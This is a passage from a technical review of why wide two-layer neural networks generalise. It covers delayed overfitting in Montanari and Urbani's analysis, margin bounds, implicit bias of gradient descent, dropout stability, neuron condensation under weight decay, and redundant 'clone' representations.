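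In a linear committee network, the combined weight vector moves like that of a single neuron with a larger step size, so gradient flow from very small weights ends at the same function for every $K$. The error still peaks near $n=d$, but adding neurons doesn't move the network towards or away from that peak. Double descent therefore isn't a general reason for wider two-layer networks to do better.

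### Learning first and overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed a nonlinear network from the start of training until it had memorised its labels. The labels are $y=\varphi(u\cdot x)+\sigma\zeta$, where $u$ is a fixed unit vector, so the network has one feature to learn. The output is an average over neurons, and all output weights start at the same order-1 value. Gradient flow trains both layers on $n$ fixed examples while keeping the incoming weight vectors at constant length.

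The analysis holds the ratio $\alpha=n/(Kd)$ fixed. In the main case $\alpha=0.3$, which gives more than three first-layer weights per training example. To make the equations solvable, the analysis replaces each training example's error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. It then takes $n$ and $d$ to infinity together, and afterwards lets $K$ grow. SGD runs on real networks with $d=200$ and $n=\alpha Kd=60K$ training examples behaved much as the approximation predicts.

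At times of order 1, the network learns the feature and the mean-field equations apply. Because the neurons start alike, two numbers describe them: the common output weight $v$ and the overlap $r$ of each neuron's direction with $u$. They follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\alpha\big[\hat\varphi(r)-v\,h(r^2)\big],\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\alpha\,v\,(1-r^2)\big[\hat\varphi'(r)-v\,r\,h'(r^2)\big].$$

Here $\hat\varphi(r)$ is the average product of the target and a neuron's response, and $h(q)$ is the average product of the responses of two neurons with overlap $q$. Apart from the shared feature, the neurons point in independent directions, so their overlap with each other is $r^2$. In the main example, $\hat\varphi(z)=h(z)=0.9z+z^3/6$, as if the target were a single neuron of the student's own kind. Both $v$ and $r$ then tend to 1 and the test error $E$ tends to zero, despite the noisy labels. (Montanari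 and Urbani measure half the squared error against noisy labels, so their value tends to $\sigma^2/2$.)

The infinite-width limit does not capture the next stage of training. At finite width, the output weights keep growing, at first by an amount proportional to $t/K$. Meanwhile, the neurons turn away from the feature just enough to keep their average correlation with the target unchanged. Once $t$ is of order $K$, these small changes have added up, and the network starts to fit the noise.

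| Time | Output weights | Overlap with the feature | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Rises towards 1 | Falls | Falls, close to training error |
| Between 1 and $K$ | Grow slowly | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order $K$ and later | Reach order $\sqrt K$ | Falls to order $1/\sqrt K$ | Falls to zero | Rises |

In the last stage, the network loses most of what it had learned. Numerical solutions show that the product $vr$ stays close to 1. The part of the output that is linear in the feature depends on this product, so it survives. The cubic part depends on $vr^3$, which is only of order $1/K$ by then. The neurons' own nonlinear responses also no longer average out, because their contribution to the error is proportional to $v^2/K$. The formula for networks with frozen output weights, which closely matches this stage, gives

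$$E\approx\big[h(1)-h'(0)\big]\Big(1+\frac{v^2}{K}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, this puts the final error between 0.17 and 0.21. The best linear fit to the target has an error of 0.17, so a network that had learned the target almost perfectly ends up slightly worse than a linear model. The best time to stop is at the end of the first stage.

### Why fitting the noise takes so long

A neuron has $d$ adjustable incoming weights, so it can correlate its responses with $n$ random labels only to a degree of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. An average over neurons can't do better than its best member, however many neurons there are. The network can make up for this only by having large output weights. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett makes this precise. To reproduce noise of size $\sigma$, the average size of the output weights must be at least

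$$\frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac nd}=\frac{\sigma\sqrt\alpha}{L}\,\sqrt K,$$

where the constant $L$ depends on the activation function.

The output weights reach this size slowly. Each grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between its neuron's responses and the remaining training errors. Once these errors are mostly noise, the rate is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. Growing to about $\sigma\sqrt{n/d}$ at that rate takes a time of order $n/d$ in the units of the distributional dynamics. In Montanari and Urbani's units, times are larger by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so $n/d$ becomes $K$. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with their solution for pure-noise labels, where the output weights grow as $t/\sqrt K$ before levelling off.

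The size of the output weights therefore changes slowly enough that, at any moment late in training, the training and test errors are close to those of a network trained with its output weights fixed at their current value.

If the output weights start at order $\sqrt K$, as in the kernel limit, the network lacks this protection. It first learns the best linear approximation to the target, and its neurons then move in directions unrelated to the feature. If the starting weights are above a threshold, the network fits the noise at times of order 1, so a very wide network can overfit early or late depending on its initialisation.

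A rigorous bound, which doesn't use the Gaussian approximation, confirms part of this account. Gradient flow never raises the training error, which limits how fast an output weight can grow. With high probability, every output weight stays below $a_0+a_1t$, where $a_0$ bounds the starting values and $a_1$ doesn't depend on $K$ if $\alpha$ is fixed. For bounded activation functions, the gap between test and training error is then at most

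$$\frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt K}.$$

The gap stays small while $t$ is well below $K^{1/4}$. For $K=10{,}000$, that is a time of about 10, up to constants, whereas the approximate theory predicts overfitting at about 10,000. The bound is so conservative because the proof allows every neuron to correlate fully with the training errors, which no neuron can do if the errors are mostly noise. A separate theorem shows that real networks follow the equations for $v$ and $r$, but only up to times of order $(\log K)^{1/3}$.

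### Do larger networks overfit later?

Montanari and Urbani conclude that, at fixed $\alpha$, overfitting starts later in larger models. Fixing $\alpha$ means that a network with twice as many neurons also gets twice as many examples per input dimension. For $\alpha=0.3$, a network with 100 neurons has $n/d=30$ and one with 400 neurons has $n/d=120$. The wider network needs output weights twice as large to fit the noise, but only because it has four times as many noisy labels. $K$ enters Bartlett's bound and the estimated overfitting time only through the substitution $n/d=\alpha K$.

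An appendix to the same paper instead holds $n/d$ fixed in a simplified setting, where the labels are pure noise with $\sigma=1$ and the output weights are frozen at 1. In the limit of large width, the network can fit the labels only if $n/d$ is below about 1.18. With $d=100$ and $K=1{,}000$, for example, it has 100,000 first-layer weights but can fit only about 118 random labels. Adding more neurons hardly changes that number, because the output weights can't grow.

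Below the threshold, the time needed to fit the noise is proportional to $K$, but this isn't a benefit of width, because learning a real feature slows down equally. Learning speed in these equations is proportional to $n/(Kd)$, so at fixed $n/d$ everything takes $K$ times as long. In the units of the distributional dynamics, where the learning rate grows with width, the time to fit the noise stays the same as the network widens.

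| Effect of doubling the width | Training set doubles too | Same training set |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights needed to fit the noise | Grow by a factor of 1.4 | Unchanged |
| Time to learn the feature | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Time to fit the noise | Doubles | Unchanged |

The times in the table are in mean-field units. The last column combines the appendix with the estimate above, so for networks that train both layers it is an inference rather than a published result. The column agrees with the mean-field limit, which does not depend on $K$ and so predicts that all sufficiently wide networks overfit a given training set on the same schedule.

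The appendix does not compare test errors, so it does not show whether the wider network is better on the same data at the best stopping time.

### Small training sets

Goldt and colleagues simulated committee networks of different widths trained on the same data. In one-pass training, surplus neurons in these networks only add noise. They used a teacher with four neurons, $d=784$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, and repeated each experiment with ten different training sets.

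With $50d$ examples (39,200, close to the size of MNIST), the best nonlinear student had as many neurons as its teacher, as in the one-pass theory, but with only $4d$ examples it had more. Linear students did best with a single neuron in both cases. Gradient flow would give the same linear function at every width, and with more examples than input dimensions a linear student can't fit all the noisy labels. SGD therefore keeps fluctuating, and a wider committee fluctuates more because its effective step size is larger.

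A form of double descent may explain why wider nonlinear students generalise better when trained on the small set. A four-neuron student, the same size as the teacher, has 3,136 first-layer weights, exactly the number of examples in that set. In a linear model, generalisation is worst when the numbers of weights and examples are equal. If the same is true here, four neurons is the worst width for the student. Goldt and colleagues did not test this idea, and the results of Ba and colleagues give reason to be cautious about counting weights in this way.

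As a partial check based on early stopping, they also recorded the lowest test error that each student reached during training. ReLU students hardly overfitted, while students with S-shaped neurons overfitted noticeably, but the lowest error depended on width in much the same way as the final error. So late memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Wider students may instead find the teacher's neurons more reliably from few examples, as they do in the noise-free experiments of Bach and Chizat. Distinguishing between these explanations would require varying the noise level and the number of examples separately and recording how often students of each width get stuck.

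### Margins in classification

For classification, one argument favours width on a fixed training set. Suppose the labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of the output is the prediction. A network's normalised margin is the smallest value of $y_if(x_i)$ over the training set, after rescaling all the weights together so that their squares sum to 1. A large margin means that even the least certain training example is far from the decision boundary. Test error here is the share of new inputs that the network misclassifies.

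Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that the best achievable normalised margin cannot fall when a ReLU network gets wider. A wider network can copy the smaller one and set its remaining weights to zero, which changes neither the output nor the total length. They combined this with an existing bound, according to which the test error is at most of order

$$\frac{C}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

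where $\gamma$ is the margin and $C$ the length of the longest input. Apart from smaller terms, the bound contains the width only through $\gamma$, so it can only improve as neurons are added. In a linear model, by contrast, adding features makes the inputs longer and can worsen the bound.

To apply the bound, one has to know that training finds the largest margin. Wei and colleagues showed that it does if one adds a very weak penalty on the squared weights to the logistic loss and reaches the global minimum. Roughly, the loss is then

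$$e^{-\gamma\|\theta\|^2}+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the vector of all weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. For any given length, a larger margin gives a smaller loss, and as $\lambda$ tends to zero this preference decides which solution wins.

In one of their examples, the label is $+1$ if the first two coordinates are $(\pm1,0)$ and $-1$ if they are $(0,\pm1)$, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons can compute $|x_1|-|x_2|$, which gives a normalised margin of $1/8$. Every wider network can have at least this margin, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for any width of at least four neurons. They also proved that the corresponding kernel method needs on the order of $d^2$ examples.

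The best margin stops rising by width $K=n+1$. When the layers are optimally balanced, the $n$ training outputs of a network of total squared length 1 are half a weighted average of the outputs of single neurons. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such average in $n$ dimensions needs at most $n+1$ neurons, so under the margin argument, further width brings no improvement. Redundant neurons are still possible, since splitting a neuron into several copies leaves the total squared length unchanged.

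*Regularization Matters* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, measured how test error and margin change with width. On synthetic data from a ten-neuron teacher with 20 inputs, the test error fell and the margin rose as the width grew from 16 to 1,024 neurons. These results are averages over only the runs that reached zero training error, which included every run at 128 neurons or more. The same trends held on MNIST from 64 to 32,768 neurons, but with only one run per width. Since a trained network may not reach the largest possible margin, the margin may have risen partly because wider networks were easier to train.

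### Which solution gradient descent selects

Gradient descent can favour large margins even without a penalty. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020), Chizat and Bach studied gradient flow on the logistic loss at infinite width. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. The examples with the smallest margins then dominate the gradient, and the neurons that increase those margins grow fastest.

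They proved that if the neurons initially point in all directions and their distribution, rescaled to a fixed total, converges, then the limit has the largest possible margin. As width and training time both go to infinity, the margin of a finite network approaches the same value. The proof requires a differentiable activation function such as the squared ReLU, and covers ordinary ReLU only under stronger assumptions. The result gives no convergence rate in width or time, so it does not predict whether 1,000 neurons will do better than 100.

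The selected solution also depends on when training stops. In an experiment with two inputs and very large starting weights, the network first approached the largest-margin classifier of a kernel method and only later the one the theorem describes. These two classifiers can need very different amounts of data. When the classes differ in only $r$ directions, Chizat and Bach's error bound for the network contains a ratio of lengths raised to a power of about $(r+3)/2$, compared with about $(d+3)/2$ for the kernel method. In their experiments with $r=2$ and $d=15$, these powers are 2.5 and 9.

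Even the better bound is too loose to predict the actual error. The ratio is about 15 in that experiment, and with 256 training examples the main term would be about 60 if its unspecified constant were 1, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound does show how the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions.

Label noise explains why these results differ from those of Montanari and Urbani, who found that training until the network fits its data makes it generalise worse. If the labels are random signs, a network of total squared length 1 can have a margin of at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, whatever its width. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the bound is then of order 1, so it guarantees nothing. Large margins are useful when a simple rule separates the classes, but a network that also has to fit wrong labels may not achieve them.

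Like the classical bounds, bounds that do not use the margin can rise with width while the error falls. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, derived bounds that one can compute before training. When SGD trains both layers, the constant in these bounds contains the factor $d+K$. With $d=784$ inputs, going from $K=100$ to $K=10{,}000$ neurons makes this factor about 12 times larger.

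## Redundant neurons observed in trained networks

A trained network can contain several kinds of redundant neurons, which differ in the effect of removing one. The neurons in the table are ReLUs with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, except in the bottom row, which gives the neurons' responses directly.

| Kind of redundancy | Example | Effect of removing a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Two neurons compute $\max(0,x)$, with output weights 1 and 2 | None, if the other neuron's output weight becomes 3 |
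| Inactive neurons | One neuron computes $\max(0,x-2)$, which is always zero here | None |
| Linear combinations | Three neurons compute $x+1$, $x+2$ and $x+3$, with output weights 1 | None, if on removing $x+1$ the other output weights become 3 and 0 |
| Groups with independent noise | Four neurons respond with $a+\epsilon_1$, $b+\epsilon_2$, $a+\epsilon_3$ and $b+\epsilon_4$ | The output keeps both features but becomes noisier |

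In the bottom row, $a$ and $b$ are useful features of the input. The $\epsilon$ terms vary from input to input but are unrelated to the features and to each other. If each has variance $s^2$ and every output weight is $\tfrac12$, the network outputs $a+b$ with noise of variance $s^2$. Removing the fourth neuron and doubling the second's output weight raises the variance to $1.5s^2$, and removing the third and fourth and doubling the output weights of the other two raises it to $2s^2$. These extra neurons therefore improve the trained network's predictions, whereas the other kinds can only have mattered during training.

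Removing the other kinds of redundant neuron can still change the network's output. The inactive neuron in the table would become active on a new input of $x=3$. Removing $x+1$ and scaling up the remaining two neurons by 1.5 changes the output from $3x+6$ to $3x+7.5$.

### Removing neurons at random

In the mean-field description, neurons are interchangeable, so a wide network can lose many of them at random with little effect on its output. This property is called dropout stability, and Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019) proved it in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* for one-pass SGD with small steps and bounded activation functions. If one keeps $s$ neurons and averages over only those, the test error changes by at most about $\sqrt{\log s/s}$ times a factor that grows exponentially with training time. The bound does not depend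 on the input dimension or the number of neurons removed.

The proof uses propagation of chaos to show that the outputs of the full and reduced networks both stay close to the output of the infinite-width limit. It requires choosing the neurons to remove without looking at their trained weights, since removing the most important ones could change the output much more.

In two-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST, removing half of 3,200 neurons raised the classification error from below 2 percent to about 3 percent. With 12,800 neurons, the increase was only 0.35 percentage points. Four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less robust, and removing half of the 12,800 neurons in each layer added 3.6 points.

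Dropout stability doesn't show that training has created copies of neurons. Shevchenko and Mondelli also removed half the neurons from untrained networks, and the change in loss shrank with width in much the same way as it did after training. Randomly initialised neurons are already interchangeable before they have learned anything.

Dropout stability explains why a path of low loss connects different trained networks. We first shift the output of network A onto half of its neurons. The other half then have zero output weight, so we can give them incoming weights from network B without changing the loss. Finally, we gradually shift the output to these neurons. The squared error is convex in the output, so it can't rise above the larger of its values at the start and end of this last shift.

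### Neurons that gather into groups

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes condensation, in which neurons in the same layer gather into a few groups with similar outputs. ReLU neurons can be merged exactly if their incoming weight vectors point in the same direction, even if the vectors differ in length, but merging tanh neurons is only approximate.

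In one example, a 100-neuron ReLU network started from very small weights and learned a target made of four ReLU neurons. The weight vectors of its active neurons gathered into a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued. Other neurons never changed direction because they output zero on every training input and so received no gradient. This condensation also occurs in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, where it is clear in the last convolutional layer but much weaker in the first.

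Whether neurons condense depends on the size of the starting weights. Suppose both layers start at the same scale and each neuron initially contributes about $K^{-\gamma}$ to the output. As $K$ grows, the relative change in the incoming weights during training tends to zero if $\gamma<1$, which includes the kernel limit at $\gamma=\tfrac12$. If $\gamma>1$, this change grows without bound and the neurons condense. The mean-field scaling, $\gamma=1$, is the boundary between these two regimes.

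Weight decay can make neurons condense even when they start with large weights. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 200-neuron ReLU network on four noise-free points from a target made of two ReLU neurons. Gradient descent on all four points fitted them within about 450 steps, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. The neurons then shrank until about step 16,000, and by step 80,000 the active ones had formed two main groups. The test error fell long after the training error. Without weight decay, the network also fitted the points quickly, but its neurons did not condense.

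Weight decay shrinks a neuron's weights without turning them, so it affects their direction only indirectly. It prevents the network from fitting the labels exactly, and the remaining training error is roughly proportional to the decay strength divided by the size of the network's kernel. As the weights shrink, so does the kernel, and the remaining error grows. The gradient of this error turns each neuron towards a direction in which it can reduce the error most. For one-dimensional inputs, Xu and colleagues proved that $n$ examples give at most $4n$ candidate directions. Under further conditions, neurons near the same candidate direction approach each other exponentially.

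Neurons that are inactive on every training input keep the same weight direction, but weight decay shrinks their contribution. In this experiment, their contribution falls by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about nine million, over the full run.

The groups need not match the target's neurons. For targets made of three ReLU neurons, the trained networks had more than three groups. In the denoising solution, by contrast, every group copies one target neuron.

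### How few distinct neurons are left

Mean-field theory gives an upper limit on the number of groups in an infinitely wide ReLU network. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, studied one-dimensional inputs and SGD with weight decay and a little Gaussian noise added to the weights. As the added noise tends to zero, the trained network approaches a piecewise linear function with at most three kinks between neighbouring training inputs. This limit depends on the number of training examples, although a network with $K$ neurons could have $K$ kinks. The solution is not always the simplest possible. In one example with 1,000 neurons, the function had two kinks where one would have been enough.

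Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, extended this to inputs of any dimension and showed that the neurons themselves align, which a simple output function alone would not prove. Their argument divides the space of incoming weights and offsets $z=(w,b)$ into regions. Within a region, a neuron is active on the same training examples everywhere, so its potential, including weight decay of strength $\lambda$, is

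$$\lambda\Big[v\,q\cdot z+\tfrac12\big(v^2+|z|^2\big)\Big],\qquad q=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\,(x_j,1).$$

The best output weight is $v=-q\cdot z$, which leaves

$$\frac\lambda2\big(|z|^2-(q\cdot z)^2\big).$$

Where this expression is positive, weight decay shrinks the neurons to zero. It can't be negative at equilibrium, since neurons would then grow without limit. Neurons of non-zero size can therefore remain only where the expression is zero, along at most two directions in each region. Some of these directions lie on borders between regions, and the total number is at most $2D-1$, where $D$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two sets.

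For $n$ inputs on a line, $D=n$, so 10 training inputs allow at most 19 directions, however wide the network is. The limit grows rapidly with the input dimension. For 100 inputs in general position in 10 dimensions, it is about $3.5\times10^{13}$, which is too large to restrict any network one could train.

A second theorem is informative even when this number is huge. Each of the remaining groups responds to at least one training example, and no two respond to exactly the same set. In a 1,000-neuron network with two inputs, Liang and colleagues found that many neurons were near zero and the rest lay along a few directions. The theory applies in the limit of infinite width, then infinite training time, and finally vanishing added noise. It also requires that weight decay does not vanish, whereas the one-dimensional result of Shevchenko and colleagues allows weight decay to vanish.

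### Groups that act as copies

In deeper networks, a group of neurons can be redundant even if no single neuron has a copy. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, trained a fully connected network to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They trained all the networks with weight decay, then removed all but a random subset of neurons from the last hidden layer and measured the classification error without retraining. They repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size.

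| Task | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Critical subset size | Separate subsets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 512 | About 50 | About 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 | About 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 200 | About 5 |

Above the critical size, a subset of $s$ neurons classifies almost every training example correctly. Its test error exceeds that of an ensemble of 20 full networks by an amount proportional to $s^{-1/2}$. A separately trained network with $s$ neurons in its last hidden layer has roughly the same test error as the subset. Below the critical size, the error falls faster with each added neuron because new neurons still add missing features. An appendix gives approximate critical sizes of 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100.

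Doimo and colleagues examined what the subsets contain by using linear regression to predict the whole layer's responses from a subset's. Above the critical size, the prediction explained nearly all of the variance, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. Smaller subsets left larger, correlated errors, which suggests that they lacked features shared by several neurons outside the subset. A subset above the critical size is therefore a noisy copy of the whole layer, and they call it a clone.

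In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlations fell until about epoch 160, when the full network's training error reached zero. Over the next 20 epochs, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the test error improved slightly.

Clones appeared only in networks that used weight decay and fitted their training data. When Doimo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without weight decay, the correlations stayed high and the error did not follow the $s^{-1/2}$ law. Clones were also absent from networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Even the widest of these networks, with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, misclassified about 8 percent of the training images. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) links the critical subset size to the smallest width at which a full network fits its training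 set.

### Comparing clones with the denoising solution

Doimo and colleagues connect their clones with the denoising solution, in which individual neurons copy a teacher neuron and share almost all of their errors. But a clone is a group of dozens or hundreds of neurons, and its errors are largely independent of those of other clones. The networks with clones are also deep and trained on the same examples many times, whereas the theory of the denoising solution covers two-layer networks trained on fresh data.

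The error also falls for different reasons. In the denoising solution, a smaller effective step size explains the $1/K$ law. Averaging over independent errors can explain why larger subsets of one trained network do better, but a change in step size can't, because all the subsets come from the same training run.

The exponents do not settle which explanation applies to full networks, because one describes squared error and the other classification error. Suppose there are two classes, and the network predicts one or the other according to the sign of its output. Let this output be the infinite-width output plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $c^2/K$. The noise adds $c^2/K$ to the squared error. It changes the predicted class only for inputs whose infinite-width output is close to zero. Let $p$ be the density of such inputs at zero. If the infinite-width network classifies them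 all correctly, the noise adds a classification error of

$$p\,\langle|\text{noise}|\rangle=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{pc}{\sqrt K}.$$

Quadrupling the number of neurons would therefore reduce the added squared error to a quarter but the added classification error only to half, so an exponent of $-\tfrac12$ for classification error is compatible with a $1/K$ law for squared error.

It isn't evidence for that law either, because the relation between the two errors depends on the data. If the classes overlap and labels become nearly random at the boundary, the noise corrects almost as many predictions as it spoils, so the added classification error is of order $1/K$. Geiger and colleagues found a $1/K$ law for networks trained without weight decay, and Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay may explain the difference. Testing the law of the denoising solution would require measuring the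 squared error of two-layer networks trained on fresh examples.

### Does redundancy cause good generalisation?

Merging exact copies of neurons or removing inactive ones doesn't change the network's predictions, so having such neurons can't be why a trained network generalises well. Exact copies may still have helped during training by lowering the effective step size, but changing the learning rates would do the same.

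Clones, by contrast, improve the trained network itself. If every neuron were an exact copy of a single clone, the network would make the same predictions as that clone alone, apart from the overall scale of the output. The error in the subset experiments therefore falls because the clones differ from each other, and the number of neurons matters only because it changes the number of different clones.

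This doesn't show that clones make wide networks do better than narrow ones. When Doimo and colleagues made an ImageNet network four times as wide, its test accuracy rose from 77.6 to 79.5 percent, although no clones formed. On CIFAR-10, widening only the last part of a narrow network didn't change its test error, but the error fell when they kept the last hidden layer at 128 neurons and widened the other layers. That last hidden layer still contained clones of about 16 neurons each, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of clones from that of better features.

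Switching weight decay on or off also doesn't settle whether condensation lowers test error. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, condensation and the late fall in test error both depended on weight decay, but weight decay also keeps the weights small, which could lower the test error by itself. Liang and colleagues point out that having few distinct neurons doesn't guarantee a low test error, partly because their upper bound on the number of distinct neurons grows with the training set. They suggest deriving a guarantee from a bound on the slope of the learned function instead, and stronger weight decay tightens the bound on the slope.

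More redundancy may not always help. In *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) argue that networks generalise best at an intermediate level of redundancy. Their experiments were meant to illustrate their theory and used masked autoencoders (networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of images), so the results are weak support for a general rule.

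A better test would vary redundancy while holding width, training data and weight decay fixed. One could add a penalty during training that makes the neurons' responses either more similar or less similar, then compare networks with the same training error and total weight size. Higher test error in the less redundant networks would be good evidence that redundancy itself helps. If test error did not differ, redundancy would more likely be a by-product of the conditions that make wide networks generalise well.
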